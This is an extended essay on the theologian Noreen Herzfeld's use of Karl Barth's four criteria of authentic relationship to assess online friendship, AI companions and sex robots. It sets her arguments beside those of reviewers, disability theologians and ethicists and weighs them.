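# Noreen Herzfeld on AI companions, sex robots and authentic relationship online

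## The image of God and the four criteria of an authentic relationship

Noreen Herzfeld is a computer scientist and theologian who has studied what people want from artificial intelligence since the 1990s. Much of her writing is about whether a person can have an authentic relationship through a machine, as friends try to on a video call, or with a machine, as some users of AI companions (chatbots that serve as a friend, confidant or romantic partner) believe they do. She judges this by four criteria from the Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth (1886–1968). Barth wrote them to explain what makes a human being human, as part of an old argument over the line in Genesis that God made people in his own image.

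Herzfeld grew up Lutheran and majored in sacred music and mathematics at St. Olaf College, then did graduate work in mathematics and computer science at Penn State. In a podcast interview from shortly before her 2023 book, the Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 67*, she recalls that she loved logic because it was clean, and a program either ran or it didn't. She became a Quaker in graduate school, partly because churches were giving up organ and choral music for praise bands. She then joined the faculty of St. John's University in Collegeville, Minnesota, where the Benedictine monastery also influenced her faith. While teaching artificial intelligence there, she began to wonder why people want to make computers in their own image when computers are most useful for things people do badly. She spent a sabbatical on the question and got nowhere. She decided it was a question about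 human values and went to the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley for a doctorate in theology, where she read Barth. She now directs a programme in Benedictine spirituality and ecotheology at St. John's seminary. In The UpWords Podcast's *AI, Theology, and What It Means to Be Human* (2026), she advises most people not to use AI.

### Reason, function, relationship

Genesis 1 contains no explanation of how human beings resemble God, and theologians have proposed several. Herzfeld (2002), in *Creating in Our Own Image*, sorted them into three groups. Christian writers up to Thomas Aquinas mostly looked for the image in something each person possesses, usually reason, which Aristotle had thought separates people from other animals. Twentieth-century biblical scholars such as Gerhard von Rad looked for it in the function human beings serve. Von Rad thought God had placed them on earth to uphold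 his rule, as ancient kings put up statues of themselves in provinces where they did not appear in person. Barth held the relational view that the image lies in relationships with God and with other people, not in any capacity or task of the individual.

Herzfeld's more unusual claim is that computer scientists, trying to make something in the image of human beings, went through the same ideas. Early researchers in symbolic AI treated thought as the manipulation of symbols by fixed rules, which corresponds to the image as reason. Their programs did well at calculus but badly at things a two-year-old can do, such as recognising a face in a new setting. In the 1980s many researchers settled for systems that did one task, and judged them by results. Her example of this functional approach is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which calculated 200 million moves a second and had nothing like intuition.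 Her relational examples in 2002 were the Turing Test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner conversing by text cannot tell it from a person, and Cog and Kismet, robots at MIT that learned simple skills through contact with researchers. By March 2026, when she gave the lecture *AI x Faith* for Upper House, a Christian centre in Madison, Wisconsin, chatbots had replaced these as her example of relational AI, and she called the two histories "the exact same progression".

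The parallel fits the history of AI only loosely, since Turing proposed his test in 1950, before anyone had built the symbolic programs that are supposed to come first. Herzfeld set out the parallel at length in her 2002 book *In Our Image*. In a review of the same name, Dennis Weiss complained that she had to distort the field somewhat to make the parallel work. He pointed out that symbolic researchers had embraced the Turing Test too, and that she had left out neural networks, by then a dominant approach. The omission seems more important now because today's chatbots run on neural networks. Herzfeld said in the Upper House lecture that large language models had surprised many people in her field. Edwards (2002) was less critical in *Our robots, ourselves*. He found the book lucid and recommended it highly, though he noted that she did not address whether a machine with a real mind is feasible.

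The force of Weiss's criticism depends on how Herzfeld uses the parallel. In her 2002 book she used it as evidence, arguing that the search for AI and the films people make about it reveal that human beings are relational at heart. A distorted history is poor support for that claim. But she has another reason for the relational view, which doesn't depend on computing. People differ in how well they reason and how much they can do, so if the image of God is reason or function, newborn babies, some disabled people and people near death may fall outside it. The attraction of relationship, as she put it in 2026, is that it "doesn't leave anybody out". In her 2002 essay she mentions a 93-year-old friend who can do very little any more, and insists that this friend remains in the image of God.

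### What Barth asks of both parties

Barth's argument, in volume III/2 of his *Church Dogmatics*, starts from God. In Genesis God says "Let us make humankind in our image", and Barth took the plural to mean that there is both an "I" and a "Thou" within God, one who calls and one who answers. The next verse has "male and female he created them", so humanity also begins as a pair. Christians believe that God is a Trinity, Father, Son and Holy Spirit in one being. Herzfeld summarizes the argument in her lectures by saying that God is a relationship, and therefore people image God when they are in relationships.

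Durheim (2011), in *The Human as Encounter*, explains that Barth compared the relations within God to God's relation with humanity, rather than directly to relations among people. He made the connection to human relationships through Jesus, in whom he saw a human being who lived wholly for others, and he measured other human relationships against that life. Wolfhart Pannenberg, a later German theologian, suspected that Barth had instead projected onto God the I–Thou philosophy of his contemporary Martin Buber. Herzfeld reports this criticism in a note to the 2002 essay but does not pursue it. If Pannenberg is right, the criteria can no longer claim to rest on revelation, though they might still describe a good relationship. A reader without Barth's faith would have to judge them on that basis anyway.

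Barth called a relationship of this kind an encounter. Herzfeld's term is authentic relationship, and she requires all four of his criteria for it.

The two parties must look each other in the eye. For Barth, as Durheim quotes him, to see another person means "to let oneself be seen by him". Neither may watch from hiding or from a privileged position, because the two must meet as equals. Herzfeld adds that each must recognise the other as both a distinct being and a true fellow.

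The partners in an authentic relationship must speak to and hear each other. Each makes himself known and takes in what the other makes known, which goes deeper than regarding someone at a distance. Herzfeld specifies that the speech must address this particular person, express something clearly and reach that person, but she allows that it "need not be verbal". In 2002 she thought a machine would need to pass the Turing Test to meet this criterion, though mutual understanding takes more than that.

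They must aid each other. Barth wrote that he needed the help of others "as a fish needs water". On his account, refusing help is as inhuman as withholding it, so a helper who needs nothing from anyone would fail this criterion.

Finally, they must do all this gladly. In 2002 Herzfeld took this to mean that the help must be free and not coerced. She has since put more weight on gladness as a feeling, and much of her case against chatbots depends on her argument that feeling needs a body. Durheim reads Barth a little differently. On this reading, gladness makes the other three criteria possible and has little to do with a free choice between gladness and something else. Barth saw neutrality as the alternative to gladness, and if people started out neutral, fellowship would be incidental to human life, when he thought it was the core.

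### *The Artifice of Intelligence*

In *The Artifice of Intelligence*, Herzfeld (2023) asks whether people can have authentic relationships with an AI and how the spread of AI changes the way people relate to one another. After an opening chapter on what AI is, she gives each criterion its own theme and chapter.

| Barth's criterion | Herzfeld's theme | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Look the other in the eye | Embodiment | Do We Need Bodies? |
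| Speak to and hear the other | Communication | Do You Hear Me, Alexa? |
| Aid the other | Agency | AI, Agency, and Autonomy |
| Do it gladly | Emotion | AI, Free Will, and Emotion |

Each of these chapters ends with a case study of an AI application that causes trouble for human relationships. The book closes with the incarnation, the Christian belief that God took on a human body in Jesus. Herzfeld told the Beatrice Institute that even God took on flesh to have a full and authentic relationship with human beings.

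Herzfeld concludes that AIs are machines, not living things, and that they are tools, which are valuable when people use them well. She thinks tools still deserve respect. She often cites the Rule of St. Benedict, the sixth-century guide for monasteries, which tells the monk in charge of supplies to treat ordinary goods as if they were vessels of the altar. She also cites hitchBOT, a simple robot that hitchhiked across Canada and was later torn apart in Philadelphia. The robot did not suffer, she says, but the act mattered for the people who did it. She told her 2026 audience to judge their use of AI by asking whether they were substituting it for God or a neighbour, or using it to help their neighbour, as surgeons do when they use software to locate a tumour.

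Michael Toy, who reviewed the book for Reading Religion in April 2024, praised it for clearing away hype but found some errors. Herzfeld had placed a planned robot brothel in Dallas instead of Houston, which he thought harmless. He was more concerned about her statement that China gives its citizens a social credit score, since China had a loose network of provincial and city policies instead. His main reservation was about Barth.

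### Must the parties see each other?

Toy noted that disability theologians have pointed out the severe limits of any argument that makes human relationship depend on physical sight. Taken literally, "look the other in the eye" excludes blind people. The objection is especially awkward for Herzfeld because she chose the relational view on the ground that its rivals exclude disabled people.

Toy reported a second complaint, from ecotheologians, that Barth's theology is human-centred and leaves little room for the rest of creation. He was therefore not very surprised that Herzfeld, who built her book on Barth, saw robots as a threat to human relationships. He nevertheless judged that neither objection defeats the book's aims. Herzfeld's subject was technology, and she could write about it without settling the disputes among Barth's readers.

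This treats her too leniently on the charge of human-centredness. If encounter can by definition happen only between human beings, or between them and God, a machine fails before anyone has examined it, and chapters of testing add nothing. To exclude machines, Herzfeld needs reasons that would persuade someone who had never read Barth. She has some, chiefly the argument about emotion and bodies, and her verdict on AI is only as strong as those reasons. She is a less obvious target than Barth when the charge concerns the rest of creation, because by Weiss's account she had concluded in 2002 that the relational view assumes no essential difference between humans and other creatures.

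The objection about sight is easier to answer, and Herzfeld had answered it herself two decades before Toy's review. She wrote in 2002 that looking another person in the eye means that the other has a body, but that it is more important "to be open to mutual self-disclosure". A blind person can do this as well as anyone, and it is close to what Durheim finds in Barth. Even the 2023 theme of embodiment does not strictly require sight, since people can be bodily present to each other through voice and touch. The objection therefore applies more to Barth's wording than to Herzfeld's interpretation of it.

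Openness still excludes some people, because disclosing oneself is also an ability, and a newborn may not have it in any ordinary sense. Joanna Leidenhag, writing on autism, argues that relational accounts of the image of God can exclude people who do not or cannot relate in one particular way. She finds contemporary theologians who say outright that autism prevents some people from bearing that image. Molly Haslam, a physical therapist and theologian, proposes a wider standard, in which to image God is to respond to the world in any of many ways. She describes people with profound intellectual disabilities who take part in mutually responsive relationships through their bodies, without using symbols. Herzfeld's remark that speech need not be verbal allows for such responses.

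Machines respond too, so a standard of responsiveness broad enough to include every human being may also include a robot. Weiss's review describes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's visit to Cog, a robot at MIT. Cog's head turned to follow her, and she was embarrassed to find that this made her happy and that she was competing with another visitor for its attention.

One solution is to separate who bears the image from which relationships are authentic. On Herzfeld's account of Barth, the image exists first in God's relationship with people and only secondarily in their relationships with each other. A baby then bears the image whatever it can do, and the four criteria can stay demanding because nobody's humanity depends on meeting them. Barth himself did not separate the two questions so sharply, since he called action without mutual help inhuman. But the separation gives Herzfeld what she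 wants from the relational view and still lets her require a robot to meet all four criteria.

If Herzfeld takes the eye criterion as openness, though, it no longer favours meeting in person, as she also wants it to. Two people who have never been in the same room can be open with each other in letters or on a screen. Embodiment, her theme for the same criterion in 2023, clearly does favour meeting in person. In a 2020 essay on cyberspace, written between these two readings, she asked how far people can meet Barth's criteria online.

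## Whether people can have authentic relationships online

In *Do We Image God On-Line?*, Herzfeld (2020) wrote that if people image God in their relationships, the quality of those relationships is crucial for "our very identity", and not only for happiness. She also held that authentic relationships make God present among people, which has a precedent in Jesus's promise to be there whenever two or three gather in his name. When she applied Barth's criteria to relationships that exist mainly online, she was therefore asking about God's presence as well as about friendship. In *Rethinking relationships in cyberspace*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried the essay, Midson and O'Donnell (2020) found in Herzfeld's essay a "hopeful vision of authentic relationships in digital contexts".

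Herzfeld's evidence is much less cheerful. She cited a report that Facebook had disabled almost 1.3 billion fake accounts, an article headed "The Internet is Mostly Bots", and a survey in which over three quarters of Britons said their social media page was a lie. She also cited figures on cyberbullying and Jaron Lanier's *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts*. Any hope she had must have depended on what two people could do on social media if they tried, rather than on what most people do there.

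Herzfeld was already uneasy about the internet in *Living in Cyberspace* (2011), which discusses what video games and Facebook do to the people who use them. The essay opens with a school shooting in her home town of Cold Spring, Minnesota, where a 15-year-old shot two classmates. The media quickly noted that he was an avid player of video games. Herzfeld remarked that this could go without saying, since 96% of the boys in a 2003 survey of 778 students played regularly. A habit that nearly all boys share can't explain much about one of them. She made the broader claim, which is harder to test, that technology refines some abilities and curtails others, and that games and Facebook shape how people understand the world, themselves and God. Boys in grades three to five were playing for an average of 14 hours a week, long enough for games to have such an influence.

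By 2020 Herzfeld was asking about the relationship between two people rather than the effect on one person. Her students told her that players can bond in multiplayer games. In a note, she wondered how often such bonds last after the game ends.

### The four criteria on a screen

On a video call, two people can see each other's faces, but their gazes never quite meet, because each has to look at the camera to seem to look at the other. Friesen (2024), in *The Precarious Relationship Between Embodiment and Digital Religion*, reports that researchers on embodiment count the lack of eye contact among Zoom's faults. Creamer and Hemenway (2024), in *Exploring in-person*, mention research that seems to point the other way, finding that constant eye contact is one reason video calls are tiring. Both may be right, since a caller can feel stared at without ever making eye contact. A video call still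 meets Barth's demand that neither party watch from hiding. People who text can't see each other at all, but they can still be open with each other. Social media is the worst of the three, because a person can follow an acquaintance's life there for years without the acquaintance knowing.

Online contact preserves speaking and hearing better. Herzfeld told the Beatrice Institute that this criterion might seem "not so embodied", and pointed out that she and her interviewer were meeting it through computers at that moment. She also warned that physical distance compounds people's ability to be inauthentic. Fake accounts and false profiles support her warning, and the worry has grown now that chatbots can write fluent messages. But her warning is about the opportunity to deceive. People also lie in person, and two friends who have texted for ten years have had many chances to catch each other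 lying. The medium also matters. Herzfeld's 2002 rule that speech must address a particular person fits a text message but not a Facebook post, which is addressed to whoever happens to see it.

Herzfeld makes her clearest concession about aid. She told the Beatrice Institute that help can be mental or emotional, and that people can give such help through computers. A distant friend can listen, find a specialist or order groceries, but can't lift someone out of the bath.

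Herzfeld thinks that gladness needs a body. Two friends who talk online both have one, so they can still feel glad, and on her account this is the great difference between a distant friend and a chatbot. Gladness is harder to detect online, though, because people can easily type that they are delighted when they are not, and a reader can't hear their voice. Two friends may therefore meet this criterion without being certain that they have.

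None of this rules out an authentic relationship between people who meet only online. A private conversation by text or video can satisfy all four criteria as Herzfeld explained them in 2002, with openness taking the place of literal sight. The public parts of social media meet the criteria much less well.

### The narrowed neighbourhood

When the Beatrice Institute's interviewer asked Herzfeld whether AI might be a new neighbour, in the sense of Jesus's command to love one's neighbour, she answered that she feared it would "narrow the neighborhood". She said the AI with real influence was the algorithms that choose what people see on Twitter or Facebook, though robots and talking machines get the attention. The companies earn money from advertising, so they keep users looking by showing them what the software predicts they will like, and people end up in bubbles. She also blamed the algorithms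 for amplifying political emotion until Americans had split into two camps that hate each other.

These two separate mechanisms conflict a little, because software that showed people only what they liked would hide their opponents, while software that stirred up anger would presumably show them. In both cases, a company chooses a person's neighbours by what holds attention. Herzfeld thinks this defeats the purpose of having neighbours. The monks at St. John's often say that the point of community is to live with people one doesn't always get along with, because bumping up against them every day eventually wears off one's rough spots.

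Midson and O'Donnell share some of this concern. They quote Michael Raubach, who described the virtual community as a single self enclosed in "the mirrored walls of curated algorithms". They think he may be exaggerating, but they accept that people who curate their encounters may come across less that differs from them.

Research by Chris Bail, which Friesen describes, suggests that distance doesn't cause the hostility Herzfeld describes. On a network for anonymous political discussion, Bail found that people who couldn't see each other were no more aggressive than usual and showed more empathy. In one exchange, a Black woman and a white man talked constructively about police violence. The hostility therefore probably comes more from the way companies run their feeds. Herzfeld's argument is a good reason to distrust a newsfeed, but it has little bearing on a private chat between two friends,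 where no algorithm chooses who talks to whom.

### Touch and the Incarnation

Herzfeld told the Beatrice Institute that people need to be physically present and touch each other to have a relationship "in the most authentic and the deepest sense". Her evidence was the Romanian orphanages, where children whom nobody touched could not develop properly. This is weak support for a claim about adult friendship, because those children were very young and had lost far more than touch. The example also concerns what a person needs from life as a whole, rather than from each relationship. Someone who hugs her sister every Sunday can have a friend in Australia whom she never touches, and the lack of touch doesn't make that friendship defective.

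Herzfeld's theological argument draws on the Incarnation. God took on flesh to have a full relationship with people, and she stresses that this flesh brought pain, feelings and death with it. If words from a distance had been enough, God would not have needed a body. She also draws on the resurrection. The Apostles' Creed affirms the resurrection of the body, and Jesus rose with a body, though a changed one, whereas many Christians talk as if the soul leaves the body behind and goes to heaven. For Herzfeld, a human being is embodied even in eternity, so the body can't be a mere container for the person who sends the messages.

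Other theologians had already appealed to the Incarnation to criticise the internet. Midson and O'Donnell quote Douglas Groothuis, who argued that Christians fail to honour the Incarnation when cyberspace "begins to replace embodied interactions". Groothuis objects to replacing embodied interactions, which a friendship that could never have existed offline does not do.

The doctrine of the Incarnation also raises a difficulty, because if a full relationship strictly required being in the same room, the Incarnation would have provided one with Jesus only for a few people in first-century Palestine. Deanna Thompson makes a related point about the church, which Paul called the body of Christ, in *The virtual body of Christ and embrace of the seriously ill*, published in the same issue as Herzfeld's essay. She says that the church has been a virtual body since Paul's time, because its members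 were not always physically present to one another. In a symposium on Thompson's book in the online forum Syndicate, the Catholic theologian Richard Gaillardetz objected that Paul felt his absence from the churches he wrote to and longed to return, whereas digital contact lets people feel as if they were already there. He still agreed that Paul's bond with those churches was real.

The Incarnation therefore gives better support for ranking online relationships below in-person ones than for denying that they can be authentic. Herzfeld's terms "most authentic" and "deepest" describe degrees, while the four criteria set a minimum. Two friends can meet that minimum online and still have less than they would in person. This seems the most consistent way to read her, and it leaves room for the hope that Midson and O'Donnell found in the 2020 essay. It also fits the book she later edited with Ilia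 Delio and Robert Nicastro, *Religious and Cultural Implications of Technology-Mediated Relationships in a Post-Pandemic World* (2023). Its contributors disagree with one another, but the book starts from the premise that technology offers presence across time and space and can also substitute for relationships or filter them.

### Whether life online is disembodied

Some theologians would reject even the ranking. Creamer and Hemenway argue that online spaces are "differently embodied spaces, not disembodied spaces". Creamer writes that when Hemenway texts her, she hears a chime and feels her watch vibrate, and her breathing and heart rate change. That is surely true, but Herzfeld doesn't need to deny it, because the dispute is over whether either person's body is present to the other, rather than whether each person has one.

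The philosopher Lucy Osler, on whom Friesen relies, goes further. She imagines texting with a man called Diego and argues that his pace, word choice and wild punctuation express him directly, much as a tone of voice would. She adds that it would be worryingly ableist to insist that people perceive each other with every sense. But she already knows Diego offline, which makes this an easier case than that of two people who have never met. A study of online gamers by David Ekdahl and Osler comes closer to that harder case. The players recognised different styles in how other people moved their avatars, and they experienced bots differently from people.

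Herzfeld's remark about distance doesn't explain how the damage happens, but the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs offers an explanation. In person, he argues, other people resist what we imagine about them. On a screen they resist less, so we fill the gaps ourselves, and on this view that is a greater danger than a friend lying to us. Osler and her colleague Dan Zahavi reply that people also project onto those they meet in person, as anyone who has experienced racism knows. They also point out that meeting in person makes many autistic people anxious, and that autistic communities have flourished online. They object to treating physical presence as the "gold standard" for everyone. Their examples count against a universal rule that closer is better, but they don't show that Fuchs is wrong about the cases he has in mind, such as a person who falls in love with a profile.

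Justin Bailey takes a position between the two sides. Like Herzfeld, he starts from creation, the Incarnation and the resurrection, and he concludes that the body still governs what things mean to people online. People can extend their bodies through tools, but the further they extend them, the weaker their grip on the world. He wants Christians to look for the places where bodily life is already at work online.

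Thompson's own experience is the hardest case for Herzfeld. Thompson was sceptical of digital technology until she fell ill with stage IV cancer and friends began to follow her illness through CaringBridge, a website where patients post updates. For months after the diagnosis, she mostly couldn't speak in full sentences about what was happening to her. Visitors saw how weak she was but learned little else. In her written updates she could say that she was afraid of dying and that her faith was failing, and her readers responded with prayers and care that fitted her situation. Her local church had given her a prayer shawl on the day of the diagnosis. As the news spread online, five more arrived in the post from churches around the country.

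Gaillardetz found this moving but worried that virtual contact spares people the awkwardness and burdens of being together. Thompson answered that it had exposed her vulnerability. Her account refutes any claim that distance always makes people less open, though one person's description of her own illness can't show how often this happens. It also suggests Herzfeld's rule about address is too strict, since Thompson was writing to a crowd and individual people heard her.

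### A housebound person

A woman who can't leave her flat, and who knows her friends only through video calls and texts, can have authentic friendships by the four criteria. Mutual aid may even be easier for her online. The carer who comes each morning helps her and may need nothing back, but online she can sit up half the night with a friend whose marriage is ending. Herzfeld chose the relational view because it leaves nobody out, so it would be strange for her to make bodily presence a condition of authenticity and have to say that this woman has no authentic friendships.

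The woman's case is also difficult for those who defend online relationships. Osler and Zahavi defend digital contact as an addition to life offline, but the woman has very little offline life. Thompson wants online church to supplement meeting in person, and Thompson herself had visitors. Creamer's situation comes closest to the woman's, since she spent most of a year of the pandemic alone in her apartment, with dinners and conferences on a screen. Creamer maintains that such encounters are not a lesser version of anything, but she also knew that it had been 154 days since anyone who cared for her had touched her. Both can be true if the lack of touch was a deficiency in her life and not in any one of her friendships, a view Herzfeld could also accept.

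They would still differ over what other people owe the woman. Gaillardetz calls online worship a lifeline for people who can't leave home, but he regards it as an accommodation, like a televised mass. Friesen would prefer hybrid services in which some people routinely take part online, which would make her an ordinary member of the congregation. Gaillardetz's approach and Herzfeld's ranking both remind people that she is missing something, and Herzfeld's ranking gives those who live nearby a reason to visit. A friend abroad who writes every day is doing what he can, but one who lives two streets away and only texts should probably visit.

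## Religious objections to sex robots

A sex robot is in some ways the opposite of a friend on a video call, because it can lie beside its user and touch him but no person is there. Herzfeld (2017) discussed such machines in *Religious Perspective on Sex with Robots*, a chapter in John Danaher and Neil McArthur's edited collection *Robot Sex*. Danaher's introduction defines sex robots as robots that people design or use for sex and that have humanlike touch, movement and intelligence.

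McClelland (2017) reviewed the collection harshly in *Confronting Emerging New Technology*. He thought films had persuaded its contributors that such robots were imminent, when manufacturers were selling "sex dolls with at most a few additions". He also objected to the use of Martin Buber in Herzfeld's chapter. Buber held that people have only two basic attitudes to the world, addressing it as a Thou or using it as an It. McClelland called this preposterous and named paranoia and naive trust in strangers as two more. He may be right that there are more than two, but an argument against sex robots depends on the difference between meeting a partner as a person and using one as a thing, not on the total number of attitudes.

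Herzfeld's arguments here come from an interview she gave the Beatrice Institute about the chapter, shortly before her 2023 book came out. She answered as a Christian and began with how a sex robot differs from a blow-up doll. She said that artificial intelligence adds "the relational component", but soon said that the computer "isn't truly relational", so on her account it adds the appearance of a relationship.

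### Adultery, masturbation or idolatry

Religions don't share one sexual ethic, and believers who condemn sex robots disagree about what the sin is. Crosbie's *This Religion is the First to Say Sex Robots are a Sin* describes a 2014 paper by Yusuff Jelili Amuda and Ismaila Tijani of the International Islamic University Malaysia. They judged sex with a robot immoral and an insult to marriage, and thought it deserved much the same punishment as adultery, including lashes or even stoning. Crosbie's headline presents the two scholars' opinion as the position of a religion. Adultery is also an odd category for sex with a robot, because adultery requires another person.

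Herzfeld thinks sex with a robot is "closer to masturbation". In The Christian Post's *Is It OK to Have Sex With a Robot?*, the pastor Christopher Benek called it idolatry because users give a manufactured thing the worship that belongs to God. *Robots, sex slavery and the Catholic Church* (Hurd, 2025) quotes *Antiqua et Nova*, in which the Vatican calls misrepresenting AI as a person deceptive, and immoral in matters of sexuality. This objection applies better to a company that tells customers its doll loves them than to a customer who knows the doll is a machine. Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman, by contrast, told the website ATTN: in 2017 that robot partners would improve people's lives, as fire and the wheel had.

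Herzfeld's own objection is that sex is ideally meant to bond two people, and a robot can't be one of them. She later told Regina Munch of the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* that a full encounter requires consciousness, which machines as we know them cannot have. Another contributor to *Robot Sex*, Joshua Goldstein, held that a couple having intercourse literally become a single organism. McClelland replied that they would then share a circulatory system. This reply doesn't apply to Herzfeld's objection, because the bond she means is a relationship.

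Some secular writers agree with Herzfeld about what is missing from sex with robots. In *Digital love and sex?*, Charles Ess argues from virtue ethics that robots will fail to provide critical elements of human love, but he allows that they may be useful for some kinds of good sex. He and Herzfeld disagree about whether sex without that bond can be good. She calls the bond an ideal, but an act can fall short of an ideal without being wrong, so she needs a further reason to condemn sex without it.

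Herzfeld points out that Catholic and Orthodox Jewish teaching gives one objection to sex robots, because it requires sex to be open to procreation. This objection is decisive for anyone who accepts the teaching. But it would apply even to a conscious and loving robot, and it also rules out contraception, so a Protestant couple who use contraception can't consistently object to robots in this way. Herzfeld, a Quaker, presents the requirement as the teaching of others.

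### A partner that cannot refuse

Herzfeld said one of her first questions about a robotic partner would be whether it can say no. If it can't, "what you've got is a sex slave". She thought this even worse than prostitution, because the user doesn't pay the robot.

Taken literally, the charge of slavery fails on Herzfeld's own view of machines. Technology and Society's *Sex Robot Matters* (2017) defines slavery as "the coercive and controlled use of another human". A slave has a will, which the owner overrides. Herzfeld denies that robots are sentient, so there is nobody to enslave or pay. Sterri and Earp, in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, argue that if sex robots are mere machines, a user can no more harm one than harm a dishwasher. Hurd thinks that sex with a robot is always wrong, but for the same reason he says it could never be rape.

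A conscious robot built so that it couldn't refuse would be a slave. Steve Petersen argued in *Robot Sex* that future sex robots would really feel pain and pleasure and have goals of their own. *Sexbots*, a paper that draws on Tibetan Buddhism and Tantra, also imagines sentient robots, customised to meet each owner's needs for intimacy. But the owner of a conscious robot would have a second party to bond with, which would weaken Herzfeld's other objection. That objection applies best to unconscious robots, the only kind she believes in, while the slavery objection applies to conscious ones.

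Her argument therefore has to rest on how the practice affects the user. She turned to this herself in the interview, when she asked whether having such a partner is healthy and what attitudes to sex it would form. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, 2023), a book by a research group under the Vatican's culture department, makes the point more carefully. In a passage that Hurd quotes, it warns that people who treat an "apparent person as a living tool" may "grow comfortable with the experience of slaveholding". On this version, users can take on a slaveholder's attitudes even if no one is enslaved.

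Some writers propose sex robots that can refuse. Stone (2022), in *Living in the Age of the Automatic Sweetheart*, describes a proposal by Peeters and Haselager for robots that teach consent, for instance by staying inaccessible until the user asks. A robot could also refuse at random. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that the first design implies sex is always available to anyone who asks nicely. A user who forced himself on a refusing robot would also be acting out rape more vividly than with a robot that couldn't refuse. Herzfeld could add that a refusal means little if the owner can switch it off. Such a robot might still get an awkward young man used to asking, but it can't teach him that another person's wishes limit his own, because it has no wishes.

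### Whether the habit carries over

Herzfeld relies on Aristotle to argue that how people treat robots affects their own character. He held that people become virtuous by repeating virtuous acts and worse by repeating bad ones. "We are formed by everything we do", she said. Her example is the attack on the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT, and she added that robots left alone at conferences get destroyed too. The Rule of St. Benedict extends this concern to objects that look nothing like people by calling for respect for a monastery's goods.

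HitchBOT's destruction is weak evidence for this. It shows that some people will smash a humanlike machine, but they may have been just as destructive before they encountered it. Benedict's rule also offers limited support. Under it, the monk in charge of supplies hands out goods for people to use, so the rule forbids wrecking a sex robot more clearly than using one.

Aristotle's principle is stronger, but what it implies depends on which act the user is repeating. A man who acts out a rape with his robot is practising cruelty, but one who speaks kindly to it and handles it gently seems to be practising gentleness, which by the same principle ought to do him good. To condemn both, Herzfeld has to say that both are getting used to a partner whose wishes never count. The legal scholar Sinziana Gutiu, whom Stone discusses, offers some support for this, since she argues that sex robots give the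 user total control over the encounter.

People can often keep practice separate from the rest of life. A boxer can hit a bag every day without becoming violent towards other people. Stone suggests that sex robots are different because their users physically rehearse what they would do with a person. Someone used to switching from one sex act to another without asking might do the same to a human partner without thinking. Stone admits that a critic could dismiss this as speculation. Sparrow thinks that simulating rape debases the user's character, as laughing at a racist joke does, even if the user never mistreats anyone. This is the safest argument for Herzfeld because it doesn't depend on predicting behaviour, but it doesn't obviously apply to users who treat the robot gently.

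Whether users of sex robots come to treat people worse is a question for research. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, the chapter after Herzfeld's, called for an experimental approach and ended by complaining, "What we lack is data". The only survey in the book, by Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold, asked 198 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, what they thought of sex robots and their uses. It measured opinions about the robots, not their effect on users, and McClelland complained that the chapter gave very little information about the respondents. Five years later, Stone still thought it would be difficult to establish a link between using sex robots and unhealthy attitudes to consent, and compared the problem with the disputes over violent games and pornography.

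Evidence about sex dolls is the closest thing to a test of these objections. Some experts have suggested prescribing childlike dolls to prevent child abuse. Kathleen Richardson, who co-founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, gives evidence in *Sex Robots: The End of Love* that points to the opposite effect, according to a review on the evangelical site The Gospel Coalition. If she is right, that is a serious warning about those dolls, but their effect on people at risk of abusing children is a poor guide to how dolls affect everyone else.

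Comparing ordinary doll owners with other men would test Herzfeld's claim more directly, but the results would be hard to interpret. Owners who thought worse of women might have done so before they bought a doll. Even if the two groups thought alike, a robot that talks could still have an effect that a silent doll doesn't. A better study would interview buyers and their partners before the purchase and again some years later. Herzfeld's fear about habit is reasonable, but none of the evidence above confirms or refutes it.

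### Love made to measure

Herzfeld borrows another argument from Sherry Turkle, who said that people who turn to robot companions want love that is "safe and made to measure". Herzfeld answers that love isn't safe and shouldn't be made to measure, because the people we love challenge us to grow. She has heard people say of marriage that "you just annoy each other into heaven". A companion that is always cheerful and tells its owner what he wants to hear can't challenge him in this way. She says that an idol such as the golden calf is also made to measure, a god its makers think they can control.

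This is a better argument than the one about slavery, because it doesn't depend on there being a victim or on predicting that users will become cruel. It would also apply to more advanced robots, since an owner who set his robot to disagree with him would still be choosing how much it disagreed.

The therapist Sari Cooper has seen something like what Herzfeld fears. She told the technology magazine Stuff that her younger clients already struggle to tell the people they date what they want, and she worries about giving them a frictionless digital companion. Her clients sought help, so they may not be typical, but a partner that never misunderstands them would plausibly leave them no better at explaining themselves.

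But the argument applies only when the robot replaces people. A married man who owns a robot still faces friction with his wife. Herzfeld's claim that "love isn't safe" also needs qualifying. She means that loving someone exposes a person to change and disappointment, but a woman whose last partner beat her has good reason to want safety, and nobody should tell her that the beatings were a chance to grow.

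### Disabled and imprisoned users

The best case for sex robots concerns people who have little chance of a human partner. Ezio Di Nucci argued in *Robot Sex* that robots could give sexual satisfaction to disabled people who might not otherwise find it. Stone points out that some people can't masturbate without help, and that conditions such as dementia can make sexual health hard to manage. Robots might also spare people from doing work that prostitutes now do. Herzfeld herself mentions disabled people and prisoners, but she replies that sex with a robot doesn't fit the Christian view of sexuality, because it is closer to masturbation and the computer isn't truly relational.

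A man whose paralysis prevents him from masturbating is asking for help with that, so Herzfeld's reply that sex with a robot is "closer to masturbation" is an objection only if masturbation is wrong, which many people don't believe. Her reply does refute the stronger claim that a robot would give him what couples have. Not all Christians share her view, and the ethicist Kate Ott, in *Sex, Tech, and Faith*, considers the possibilities of intimacy with robots along with the harms. Herzfeld could take a view similar to Ott's and keep her ideal if she allowed a robot as a poor second best for someone who can't have the bond she describes.

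Other doubts are practical. Carina González González wrote in *Sexual Robots* that there was still no scientific evidence of therapeutic benefits. McClelland agreed that disabled people can reasonably expect help, but criticised Di Nucci for ignoring research on other ways to provide it, such as personal assistants or human sex workers. He also expected a true sex robot to cost over $3 million at first, more than disabled people or the agencies that support them would pay. Stone, who counted much simpler machines as sex robots, found most priced at $5,000 to $15,000.

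Herzfeld answers the cases of disabled people and prisoners together, but her argument from habit gives a prison governor some reason to refuse a robot and a carer very little. Most prisoners will eventually go home, some to partners, who will suffer if habits formed with a robot do carry over. The worry is greatest for a man in prison for rape. A paralysed man who expects never to have a partner has far less opportunity to treat one badly out of habit, and more to lose if others refuse him the robot.

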